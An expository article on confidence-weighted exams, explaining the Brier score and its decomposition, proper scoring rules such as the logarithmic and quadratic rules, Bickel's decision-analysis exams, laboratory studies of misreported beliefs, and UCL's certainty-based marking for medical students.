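# Exams that ask for an answer and a confidence

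## What an exam learns from a stated confidence

Some exams ask for an answer to each question and the probability that the answer is right. University teachers and medical schools have set such exams, and AI researchers now give them to language models. This probability is the *stated confidence*. Examiners use it to measure *self-knowledge*, the ability to tell which of one's own answers are right. Someone can have a lot or a little self-knowledge, however much they know about the subject. The name "epistemic exams" comes from the research of Loren Fryxell, an economic theorist according to Nuffield College's *Academic Profile*. Fryxell's own design scores knowledge and self-awareness separately.

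Suppose three people sit an exam of 100 questions that call for short written answers, and each gets 60 right. A writes 60% beside every answer. B writes 90% beside 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% beside the other 40, of which 6 are right. C writes 95% beside every answer. (The answers have to be written ones, or chosen from a long list. If there were only four options, nobody's best guess could sink to 15%.)

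A teacher who marks only the answers gives all three the same grade. But anyone who has to use the answers would much rather have B's script, because they could rely on the sixty answers given with 90% confidence, accept six mistakes among them, and look up the rest. A reader who believed C's stated confidence would expect five mistakes in the whole script, but it contains forty.

### The Brier score

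The usual way to put a number on this difference comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from playing the system. They knew how the marking worked, and they often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out what the weather would do. He proposed that they state probabilities and take a penalty equal to the squared error. For an exam, let $p_t$ be the stated confidence on question $t$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score over $N$ questions is

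$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - p_t)^2$$

Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty about answers that are all wrong. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones here.)

A loses $0.4^2 = 0.16$ on each right answer and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on each wrong one, for an average of 0.240. B loses 0.01 on each of the 54 right answers marked 90% and 0.81 on each of the 6 wrong ones. On the answers marked 15%, B loses 0.7225 on each of the 6 right ones and 0.0225 on each of the 34 wrong ones. B's total loss is 10.5 over 100 questions, an average of 0.105. C loses 0.0025 on each of the 60 right answers and 0.9025 on each of the 40 wrong ones, for an average of 0.3625. C would have done better by writing 50% beside every answer, which always scores 0.25.

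*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give 80% confidence are right. A and B are both perfectly calibrated. *Discrimination* is how much more confidence someone gives right answers than wrong ones, and only B shows any. *Overconfidence* is how far someone's average stated confidence exceeds the share of their answers that are right. C is overconfident by 35 percentage points, while A and B are not overconfident.

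Because overconfidence is based on two averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose someone writes 100% beside half their answers and 20% beside the other half, and gets 60% of each half right. Their average confidence is 60%, so they are not overconfident, but neither stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Calibration error* accounts for this mismatch. It is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. It is 0.40 for this person, 0.35 for C, and 0 for A and B.

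### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score mixes these qualities together, and Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to take it apart. Group the answers by stated confidence. In group $k$ there are $n_k$ answers, all with confidence $P_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them are right. Let $\bar{o}$ be the share right over the whole exam. Then

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - P_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

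The first sum is the calibration term, which penalizes groups whose accuracy differs from their label. The second is the discrimination term, which grows as the groups differ more from one another in accuracy. It is subtracted because it improves the score. The remaining term is the outcome variance, which depends only on how many answers are right. Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

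| Test taker | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| B | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

B's 0.135 is $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.2025$, because accuracy is 30 points above the overall 60% on 60 answers and 45 points below it on the other 40. C's 0.1225 is the square of the 35-point gap between 95% and 60%.

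Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter proof than Murphy's original and makes the terms easier to understand. The proof starts with a finished script and replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. The resulting drop in the Brier score is the calibration term. It then replaces all of those shares with the overall share right. The resulting rise in the score is the discrimination term, and the final score is the outcome variance.

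Doing this to C's script changes every 95% to 60%, which turns it into A's script and improves the score from 0.3625 to 0.240. A teacher who had C's past exams could make that correction without C's help, provided C stayed equally overconfident on new questions. But nobody can relabel C's script into B's, because C wrote the same number a hundred times and so gave no information about which answers are more likely to be wrong.

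A's script lacks it too. A is perfectly calibrated, which people often take to be all there is to knowing one's limits, but A's confidences don't help a reader choose which answers to trust. A reader with time to check 40 of the 100 answers on B's script can check those marked 15%, finding 34 mistakes and leaving 6 in the rest. With A's script, they might as well pick 40 answers at random, which would on average find 16 mistakes and leave 24.

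Brier had already noted that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. He wrote that one must also know how often the forecaster uses each probability, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the ends of the scale. Siegert calls a forecaster "uninformed" if their discrimination term is zero. The same two qualities matter beyond yes-or-no questions. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) characterises accurate forecasts of every type by a lack of systematic mistakes and a high information content.

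The decomposition needs some care when applied to exams, because $\bar{o}$ is now the test taker's own accuracy, whereas a rain forecaster can't control how often it rains. The variance $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks towards both ends. Someone who gets 5 questions right out of 100 and writes 5% beside every answer therefore scores 0.0475, which is better than B's score, even though B got 60 right. This person's confidences are honest, but they know almost nothing. Comparing A, B and C by their Brier scores is fair because all three got the same number right. When accuracy differs, an examiner has to consider it as well.

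The discrimination term also doesn't depend on whether the higher confidence goes with the more accurate answers. Suppose someone has B's groups with the labels swapped, stating 15% for the answers that are mostly right and 90% for those that are mostly wrong. Their discrimination term is still 0.135, because the groups differ in accuracy by the same amount, but their calibration term rises to 0.5625, which raises the Brier score to 0.6675. So the discrimination term measures how well the confidences sort the answers into groups of different accuracy, and one must check separately that the high confidences go with the right answers.

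If test takers may write any number from 0 to 100, many groups will hold only one or two answers. In the extreme case, A writes a slightly different number each time, 60.01%, 60.02% and so on. Every group then contains a single answer and has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so A appears to discriminate perfectly. Putting nearby confidences into one bin avoids this, but Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because binning discards the differences within each bin. Chance can also make honest test takers look miscalibrated, especially on small exams. An honest test taker who gives 90% to sixty answers will not get exactly 54 right each time. This noise alone would give A an average calibration term of about 0.024 on ten questions and about 0.0024 on a hundred, if the questions are independent of one another.

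### Why test takers should write what they believe

All of this assumes that test takers report their real confidence. They want a good score, and under a badly chosen scoring rule they get one by lying about how confident they are.

*Do you know what you know?*, an online quiz from the University of Cambridge's Understanding Uncertainty programme, illustrates how linear scoring can reward exaggeration. Each question has two options, and players give a confidence between 50% and 100% in the one they prefer. Suppose a player gained 10 points if right and lost 10 if wrong at 70% confidence, and gained or lost 25 at 100%. A player who is 70% sure would expect $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ points from saying so, but $0.7 \times 25 - 0.3 \times 25 = 10$ from claiming certainty. Exaggerating raises the expected score even though gains match losses at every confidence level. *Do you know what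 you know?* reports that some studies have used this rule.

The quiz itself uses a transformed Brier score. A player who states 70% confidence gains 16 points if right and loses 24 if wrong, while one who states 100% gains 25 or loses 75. For a player who is 70% sure, stating 70% again earns an expected 4 points, but claiming certainty now loses an expected 5.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, reporting the probability you believe gives the best expected score. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe this as a game against Nature. You quote a distribution $Q$, Nature reveals the outcome, and you receive a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if, for every distribution $P$ you might believe, quoting $Q = P$ minimizes your expected penalty. It is *strictly* proper if every other quote gives a higher expected penalty.

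The Brier score is strictly proper once the test taker has settled on an answer. Let $p$ be the probability they really give that answer and $q$ the number they write down. Their expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q = p$. Someone who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.21 by writing 70% and 0.30 by writing 100%.

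The condition about having settled on an answer matters because the leftover term $p(1-p)$ depends on which answer the test taker picks. Someone whose best guess has a 60% chance of being right expects to lose 0.24 by giving it and honestly stating 60%. They could lose nothing by giving an answer they know is wrong and stating 0%. When test takers can write any answer, the Brier score alone therefore rewards deliberately wrong ones. The Cambridge quiz prevents this by offering only two options and starting the confidence scale at 50%. An exam with written answers must also give credit for being right.

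### Chance, ignorance and what the examiner sees

When a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, part of the doubt is about a future that hasn't happened yet. The answer to an exam question normally exists before anyone sits the exam. Understanding Uncertainty explains the difference with a coin. Before the toss, heads has probability ½ because the outcome is open, which is called *aleatory* uncertainty. Once the coin has been tossed and covered, the outcome is fixed, but someone who hasn't looked should still say ½, while someone who has peeked and seen heads should say 1. This second kind of uncertainty is *epistemic*, and it belongs to the person rather than the coin. Two students can therefore give the same answer with confidences of 55% and 99%, and both can be honest. The Brier score works the same way for forecasts and exams, but in an exam on settled facts, a low confidence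 reflects only the student's lack of knowledge.

The examiner sees only the confidence a student reports and has to infer how sure the student actually is. That inference can fail at more than one point.

For a stated confidence to be informative, the exam taker must have a degree of certainty that a number can express. Pietraho, in *How (not?) to grade a true-or-false exam*, explicitly assumes that the exam taker has some process for determining a certainty between 0 and 1 before deriving the logarithmic scoring rule. Most people have had little practice turning doubt into a percentage. A student who writes 80% may mean "fairly sure" and would have written 70% or 85% just as readily.

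The test taker may also have a definite probability in mind and a good reason to write down a different one. As Dawid and Musio point out, the probability that minimises someone's expected penalty may differ from the one they believe. A proper scoring rule makes the two match, but that helps only with people who care about their expected score. Suppose a player of the Cambridge quiz has one question left, needs 20 more points to pass, and is 70% sure of the answer. Writing 70% earns at most 16 points, so an honest player is certain to fail. Writing 80% earns 21 points if the answer is right, which gives the player a 70% chance of passing, even though it lowers the expected score from 4 points to 3. A prize for the top mark in the class would distort reports in a similar way. And if the marks count for nothing, no scoring rule gives anyone a reason to think hard about the number.

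When an exam asks a language model each question once, the stated confidence covers only that one reply, and the model might have answered differently under another wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested models on many equivalent wordings of each question and counted knowledge as accessible if at least one wording drew a correct response. Among questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others, the median share of wordings that drew a correct response was 0.17 for Gemma, a Google model, and 0.13 for Llama, a Meta model. A confidence of 10% may therefore be accurate for a wrong reply even though the same model would have answered correctly under another wording.

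A stated confidence still gives examiners information that they cannot get from answers alone. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, observe that a multiple-choice answer reflects at best a modal belief, meaning the option that the test taker thinks most likely. They took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, added a measure of confidence and a financial incentive for truthful responses, and found that each made a difference to the measurement. Someone who is certain of option 3 and someone who barely prefers it to option 2 will give the same answer, but their stated confidence distinguishes them. It doesn't show how they divide the remaining probability. A student who writes 60% beside option 3 may put the other 40% on a single rival or spread it over all the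 remaining options.

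## Exams in decision analysis courses that take a probability for every option

In some courses on decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty, students divide 100% among all the options of each multiple-choice question instead of giving a confidence for only one. Their score depends on the percentage they gave the correct option. Bickel's *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (2010) describes such exams at Stanford, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University of Texas at Austin. Bickel's midterm has 15 questions with four options each. If a student's numbers don't add up to 100%, the teacher rescales them, and a question left blank counts as 25% on every option.

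Bickel complains that ordinary exams can give very different marks for nearly identical knowledge. A student who leans 51 to 49 towards the right option gets full marks, while one who leans 51 to 49 towards a wrong option gets nothing.

### Where the idea came from

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probability as a degree of belief, worked on this kind of exam in the early 1960s. The University of Pittsburgh keeps annotated page proofs, dated 1963–1965, of his *The Ability of Different Response and Scoring Methods*, a paper on how well such methods tell apart students who partly know an answer. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) quotes his 1965 reason for wanting a new kind of exam: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible".

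Others had the same idea at about the same time. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, credit Toda in Japan, van Naerssen and de Finetti in Europe, and Roby in the United States with independently finding scoring methods that reward honest probabilities. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, brought this work together for exams. They required the scoring to be strictly proper for students at every level of knowledge. They also found that a small change to the scoring made it work for questions to which students supply their own answers.

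Massengill and Shuford explained why the usual remedies for guessing don't work. If a wrong answer loses no marks, students should never skip a question. Many teachers therefore deduct a fraction of a mark for a wrong answer, one third when there are four options. But a student who gives an option a 30% chance still expects $0.3 - 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.07$ marks from choosing it, while skipping earns 0. Skipping is as good as answering only when all four options look equally likely, so the teacher still can't tell a slight preference from real knowledge.

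### Deriving the logarithmic rule

Suppose the score is a smooth function $f$ of the probability on the right option, and nothing else counts. A student who believes $p_1, \dots, p_4$ and writes $r_1, \dots, r_4$ expects a score of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i f(r_i)$$

At the best report, the student can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. This means that $p_i f'(r_i)$ has to be the same for every option. If honesty is to be best, it has to be the same when $r_i = p_i$, so for any two options

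$$p_i f'(p_i) = p_j f'(p_j)$$

When there are four options, $p_i$ can stay fixed while $p_j$ changes, because the other two probabilities can adjust to keep the total at 1. The equation therefore holds for all beliefs only if $x f'(x)$ equals the same constant $b$ for every $x$, which gives $f(x) = a + b\ln x$. Bickel credits Shuford and colleagues with proving that, with more than two options, no other proper rule depends only on the probability assigned to the right one. With two options, $p_j$ is always $1 - p_i$, so the equation only relates the slope at $x$ to the slope at $1-x$, and many rules satisfy it, including the quadratic one.

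The constants are a matter of convenience. If certainty in the right option is to earn 1 mark and an even spread is to earn 0, then $a = 1$ and $b = 1/\ln 4$, so the score is

$$S(p) = 1 + \frac{\ln p}{\ln 4} = 1 + \log_4 p$$

A student who gave the right option 50% earns 0.5, one who gave it 10% earns −0.66, and one who gave it 1% earns about −2.32. Each time the probability halves, the student loses half a mark. A student with a negative score on a question would have done better to leave it blank. Bickel multiplies every score by 100/15 so that a perfect exam earns 100.

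A student's expected score also splits into two informative parts:

$$\sum_i p_i S(r_i) = 1 + \sum_i p_i \log_4 p_i - \sum_i p_i \log_4\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the report is from the belief. It is never negative and is zero only for an honest report. The middle sum is minus the entropy of the student's beliefs, where entropy measures how spread out they are. An honest student can therefore expect a higher score only by having more concentrated beliefs, which a well-calibrated student can get only by knowing more.

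### The quadratic and spherical rules on the same question

Two other strictly proper rules are common. The quadratic rule scores $2r_t - \sum_i r_i^2$, where $r_t$ is the probability on the right option. This equals 1 minus the Brier score summed over every option. The spherical rule scores $r_t / \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. Both formulas include the probabilities on the wrong options. For comparison, the table rescales all three rules so that certainty in the right option earns 1 and an even spread earns 0.

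| Probabilities in %, right option first | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 40, 60, 0, 0 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 34, 22, 22, 22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 1, 97, 1, 1 | −2.32 | −1.56 | −0.98 |
| 0, 100, 0, 0 | −∞ | −1.67 | −1 |

The student in the second row gave the right option more probability than the student in the third row did, but gets a lower score under the quadratic and spherical rules for putting all of the remaining probability on a single wrong option.

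How often does this happen in a real class? Bickel reports a study of five years of Stanford midterms, which teachers had marked with the logarithmic rule. If they had used the quadratic rule instead, about 6% of students on a typical question would have scored below someone who had given the right option less probability. Under the spherical rule it would have been about 8%. On the worst question, more than 28% of the class would have been involved in such a reversal under the quadratic rule and more than 30% under the spherical one. About 10% of students would have dropped roughly 7.5% in rank. (These figures assume that students would have written the same numbers under another rule.)

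Bickel thinks students would find such reversals unfair. He also argues on statistical grounds that a teacher who wants to infer what a student knows should look only at the probability the student gave the correct option. The logarithmic rule does this, treating the student's probabilities the way Bayesian statisticians treat a hypothesis. The argument is not decisive, because a teacher might reasonably think that putting 60% on one wrong option reveals a misconception that putting 22% on each of three doesn't, and want to mark it down. The logarithmic rule can't do this, and the other two rules don't distinguish between bad wrong options and better ones. Bickel mentions rules that give partial credit for options closer to the truth, but knows of no course that has used one for grades.

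### What teachers and students found out

On a midterm taken by 166 Stanford graduate students, the class gave the right option on question 3 an average probability of less than 25%, which is lower than someone who knew nothing should give it, and gave one of the wrong options more than twice as much. An ordinary exam would probably have exposed that mistake too. Question 11 better shows the benefit of asking for probabilities. 81% of the class put the right option first, so on an ordinary exam the class would have appeared to have mastered the material, but the average probability on the right option was only 69%.

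Over five semesters, 1,030 students stated 61,800 probabilities. Bickel grouped these into bands five points wide and checked what share of the options in each band were right. In most bands, the share fell within the range that perfectly calibrated students would produce 99% of the time. The exceptions included both bands above 90%. *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009), an earlier account of the same data, found the students overconfident above 90% and well calibrated elsewhere.

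These are good results, but they don't show that each student had good self-knowledge. The data pool all the students, so overconfident students can cancel out overly cautious ones. They also include the probabilities on all four options, and almost 40% of those were below 5%. Much of the good calibration may therefore come from ruling out bad options, which Bickel says the students did very well, rather than from judging how likely their chosen answer was to be right. His 99% range also treats the probabilities as independent, although each student's four probabilities on a question have to add up to 100% and a misleading question will fool many students at once.

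Scores varied widely, and the lowest, −50, went to a student who was very confident. The student who concentrated his probabilities the most on average got only 60 out of 100, because he had overestimated his knowledge on at least one question. Students who typically put about 72% on the option they thought most likely earned some of the highest marks, because they could judge roughly how uncertain they should be.

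A student can get a score like that while answering most questions correctly. Suppose a student writes 99% beside one option on every question, splits the last 1% evenly among the others, and gets ten of the fifteen right, which would score 67% on an ordinary exam. Each right answer adds 0.99 marks and each wrong one subtracts 3.11, so the student scores about −38 on Bickel's scale.

Weekly one-question take-home quizzes gave students practice and a running measure of how well they assigned probabilities. In a class of 40 at Texas A&M University, Bickel first gave every student an "expertise weight" of 2.5%. After each quiz, he multiplied each student's weight by the probability they had given the right option, then rescaled the weights to total 100%. After six quizzes, the best student's weight was slightly above 8% and the worst student's was 0.013%. A single confident mistake could cause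 most of such a drop, because a student who gives the right option 1% loses 99% of their weight before rescaling.

Bickel then used the weights to combine the students' probabilities on the midterm. The average student scored 35. A simple average of everyone's probabilities would have scored 61, and the weighted average 68. The jump from 35 to 61 is partly due to the logarithmic rule, which always gives averaged probabilities at least as high a score as the average of the individual scores. The further 7 points suggest that six quiz questions had already given some information about whose probabilities to trust, though this was one class and one exam.

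Bickel doesn't compare the same students' calibration early and late in the course, so his data don't show whether students became less overconfident over the semester. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* compared seven methods on tests from four subject areas, and none was consistently best.

### The penalty for 0%

A student who assigns 0% to the right option gets a score of minus infinity. Bickel takes this score literally and tells students on the first day that anyone who gets it on the midterm or a quiz must drop the class or fail it. Some students leave at this point, though he doesn't know why.

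Students can protect themselves with a "safe harbor statement", which replaces every 0% with a small number of their choice. Someone who chooses 0.1% would score about −3.98 on a question after giving the right option 0%, a loss of nearly 27 points on the 100-point scale, or the full marks for about four questions. The protection applies only to zeros, so a student who writes 0.001% gets the full penalty.

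Bickel defends the rule by asking students whether they have ever been sure of something and been wrong, or mixed up the letters on a multiple-choice exam. Also, no amount of evidence could change a belief of exactly 0%. I think these are good arguments against writing 0%, but weaker ones for failing a student who does. If one slip outweighs fourteen good answers, the final mark is a very poor measure of what the student knows about decision analysis.

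In *Incentivizing Metacognition with Probabilistic Grading*, a recent proposal on PhilArchive, Mayer, Peyre and Baraniuk want to bring probability exams to a wider range of students. They accept that the danger of an infinite penalty may be justified for graduate students but doubt that it suits undergraduates or primary school pupils, so they recommend the quadratic rule. On their scale, certainty earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A student who has no idea which of four options is right has an expected score of $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ for claiming certainty in one, but a guaranteed 0.25 for spreading the probability evenly. The paper gives these scores as −2 and 0 because of an arithmetic slip, but the honest answer scores higher either way. Mayer and colleagues hope that such exams would make students less overconfident, but report no classroom trial.

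The quadratic rule is so mild that students would have almost no reason to distinguish between "very unlikely" and "impossible". If a student thinks an option has a 1% chance but writes 0% and moves the 1% to another option, the student's expected score falls by less than a thousandth of a mark. Teachers who care about that difference need something closer to the logarithmic rule.

### Students who want something other than points

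All three rules assume that students want the highest expected score. Many students would rather have a safe 70 than a gamble with a slightly higher average, and they should hedge by moving their probabilities towards an even spread.

Bickel models this with the utility function $u(P) = -e^{-P/R}$, where $P$ is the student's total course points and $R$ is their tolerance for risk. For example, a student with 70 points might be offered a gamble that would either raise their total to 100 or drop it to 0. If they would need an 80% chance of winning to accept, $R$ is about 100. If they would need 99%, $R$ is 15.75.

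Under the logarithmic rule, the best report for such a student is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+k)}$, where $k = b/R$ and $b$ is now measured in course points. If the midterm were the whole grade, $b$ would be 4.81, and the very cautious student with $R = 15.75$ whose true probabilities are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% should write about 60% for their favourite option. If the midterm counts for 20% of the grade, as it usually does in Bickel's course, they should write about 68%. Bickel recommends keeping the weight below about 25%, which limits the distortion to around 3 percentage points. He doubts that students can judge their own beliefs more precisely than that.

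Competition has the opposite effect. Bickel cites a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters who want to beat each other report more extreme probabilities than they believe. His students were well calibrated overall, which suggests that neither effect was large, but he acknowledges that the two could have partly cancelled each other out.

A pass mark can lead students to overstate or understate their confidence, depending on how many points they still need. Someone who needs a high score on the last question should exaggerate, like the Cambridge quiz player who needed 20 more points. A student who already has exactly enough points to pass, and whose probabilities for the last question's four options are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, has a reason to do the opposite. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected gain of 0.32 marks, but a 30% chance of losing 0.66 marks and failing.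 The student should instead report 25% for each option, as if they knew nothing, because this scores 0 and guarantees a pass. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, had already studied how cutoff scores and prizes might change students' behaviour.

### When explaining the incentives backfires

Even students who do want the best expected score may not report honestly. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in a laboratory. They told undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one. They then asked for the chance that the urn was red, so the honest answer was the number they had just given.

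Participants who reported $q$ won \$8 with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. This turns the Brier score into a chance of winning a prize. Since there is only one prize, even someone who hates risk should report honestly, because that gives the highest chance of winning. The experimenters told every participant that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained. Each of the groups below had 59 or 60 people.

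| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Of those reports, false and closer to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Also a short description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| The chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |

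Showing people the exact incentives almost doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of those who saw the incentives were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Another group saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

 

The last column of the table gives a share of all reports about chances other than 50%, and it suggests why people made false reports. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% can report 80% and win with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead changes these probabilities to 91% and 51%. Losing 5 points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, but it slightly lowers the overall chance of winning, from 84% to 83%. The calculator, which works out this overall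 chance for people, reduced the false reports but did not eliminate them.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because Danz and colleagues measured participants' attitudes to risk separately and found that these didn't predict who reported falsely. They also offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without mentioning beliefs, and most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. An ordinary quadratic rule, which pays money directly, had the same problem. Under that rule, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't.

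Another of their experiments is closer to an exam than repeating a known number is. Participants added two-digit numbers under a time limit, then divided 100% among finishing first, second, third and fourth in a group of four. Among those who didn't see the exact incentives, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who did, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who had only the reports from participants who saw the incentives would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

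The logarithmic rule penalizes hedging about as lightly as the quadratic rule in the middle of the scale, but more heavily near the ends. With two options, and both rules scaled so that an even spread earns 0 and certainty in the right option earns 1, a student who is 80% sure but writes 70% loses an expected 0.04 marks under either rule. A student who is 99% sure but writes 89% loses an expected 0.12 marks under the logarithmic rule and 0.04 under the quadratic rule.

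In the laboratory, participants made the fewest false reports when they were told only that honesty was best, but a teacher who uses the logarithmic rule can hardly hide what happens to a student who writes 0% for the correct option. Bickel explains the scoring system in the first lecture. For homework, his students plot their expected score against the probability they report, so they can see that it is highest when they report their true belief. They then practise every week, which the laboratory participants never did. Their good calibration is consistent with the training having worked, but he had no comparison class that sat the same exam without it.

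## Medical exams at University College London with three levels of certainty

In a scheme from University College London (UCL), medical students stated their confidence by choosing one of three levels of certainty for each answer instead of writing down a percentage. A higher level earned more marks if the answer was right and lost more if it was wrong. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at UCL, introduced the scheme in 1994 to help students at several London medical schools study. UCL began using it in formal exams in 2001. He first called it confidence-based marking and later certainty-based marking.

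| Level of certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, explains that strong students could get most answers right from superficial associations, so ordinary marking gave them little reason to think rigorously. Weaker students tried to keep up by rote learning. He describes students with good school grades in mathematics who struggled two years later to work out that a 50% drop followed by a 20% rise is a 40% drop overall. He numbered the confidence levels because words like "sure" mean different things to different people.

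### Where the switching points come from

Let $p$ be the student's probability that the answer is right. The expected marks at the three levels are

$$\text{Level 1: } p$$
$$\text{Level 2: } 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$$
$$\text{Level 3: } 3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6$$

Levels 1 and 2 have the same expected mark when $4p - 2 = p$, which gives $p = 2/3$, or about 67%, and level 2 is better above that. Level 3 becomes better than level 2 above $p = 4/5$, or 80%, where $9p - 6 = 4p - 2$. A student who is 60% sure expects 0.6, 0.4 or −0.6 marks from the three levels and should choose level 1. One who is 90% sure expects 0.9, 1.6 or 2.1 and should choose level 3. Leaving a blank is never better than answering at level 1, which can't lose marks.

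At every level the expected mark rises with $p$, so students should always give the answer they think most likely. The Brier score on its own, by contrast, can reward deliberately wrong answers. The three test takers from the start each got 60 of 100 questions right. A, who was 60% sure of everything, would use level 1 throughout and score 60. B would use level 3 for the sixty answers marked 90% and level 1 for the rest, and score 132. C, who was 95% sure of everything, would score −60.

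It is easy to choose the wrong marks for such a scheme. Gardner-Medwin criticises one, mistakenly credited to his own project, that gave 1, 2 or 3 marks for right answers and −1, −2 or −3 for wrong ones. Like the linear scoring in the first section, this rewards students for exaggerating their confidence. The expected mark is the confidence level multiplied by $2p - 1$, so a student should choose level 3 whenever $p$ is above 50% and otherwise leave a blank.

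On a true/false question, $p$ can't be below 50%, because the student would switch to the other answer, so the three levels cover the possible range fairly evenly. With more options, a student's best guess may be much less likely to be right. For such questions, Gardner-Medwin tried milder penalties of −1 and −4, which move the switching points to 50% and 75%. But more than 10,000 answers from inexperienced users suggested that people's instinctive use of the levels fitted the original penalties better, and students would have had to remember a second set of marks.

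For true/false questions, the marks roughly follow the logarithmic rule from the decision analysis exams, except that the penalty stops at −6. This limit keeps a single mistake from ruining an exam, but it also means the teacher can't distinguish a student who is 80% sure from one who is 99.9% sure, which is a big difference in medicine.

### How students used the levels

Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* reports on 107 voluntary study sessions in which students saw 6,950 true/false questions in physiology and skipped 7% of them.

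| Level | Share of questions | Share of those answers that were right | Range in which the level is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 56% | 50–67% |
| 2 | 20% | 71% | 67–80% |
| 3 | 48% | 83% | 80–100% |

Every average falls in the right range, but the 83% for level 3 is a little low. If students used level 3 only when they were at least 80% likely to be right, the average would normally be well above 80%. *Using certainty-based marking*, Moodle's current guide for students, gives about 90% as ideal. So some of these level 3 answers were probably overconfident, and in four sessions the overconfidence was too large to be due to chance.

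Students were more cautious about using level 3 in exams. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, covers 17 formal exams for first- and second-year medical students, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. He doesn't give the share of answers at each level, but reports that most students' accuracy was in the best range for each level. The others were mostly underconfident. Gardner-Medwin's slides on *Confidence-Based Marking* report 41 significantly underconfident students, 14% of the class, and 2 significantly overconfident ones. The slides give an example of each kind of student. The table adds the average mark per answer that these example students would earn, and what it would be if the examiner moved each group of answers to the level that suits its accuracy.

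| Student and level | Share right | Average mark | Average mark at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, level 1 | 83% | 0.83 | 1.47 (level 3) |
| Underconfident, level 2 | 89% | 1.56 | 2.01 (level 3) |
| Underconfident, level 3 | 99% | 2.91 | 2.91 (level 3) |
| Overconfident, level 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 (level 1) |
| Overconfident, level 2 | 59% | 0.36 | 0.59 (level 1) |
| Overconfident, level 3 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.92 (level 2) |

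Gardner-Medwin made this adjustment to the exam scores so that no student could blame a fail on poor calibration. It raised scores by 1.2% on average, and by more than 2% on 18% of papers because of underconfidence and on 3.1% of papers because of overconfidence.

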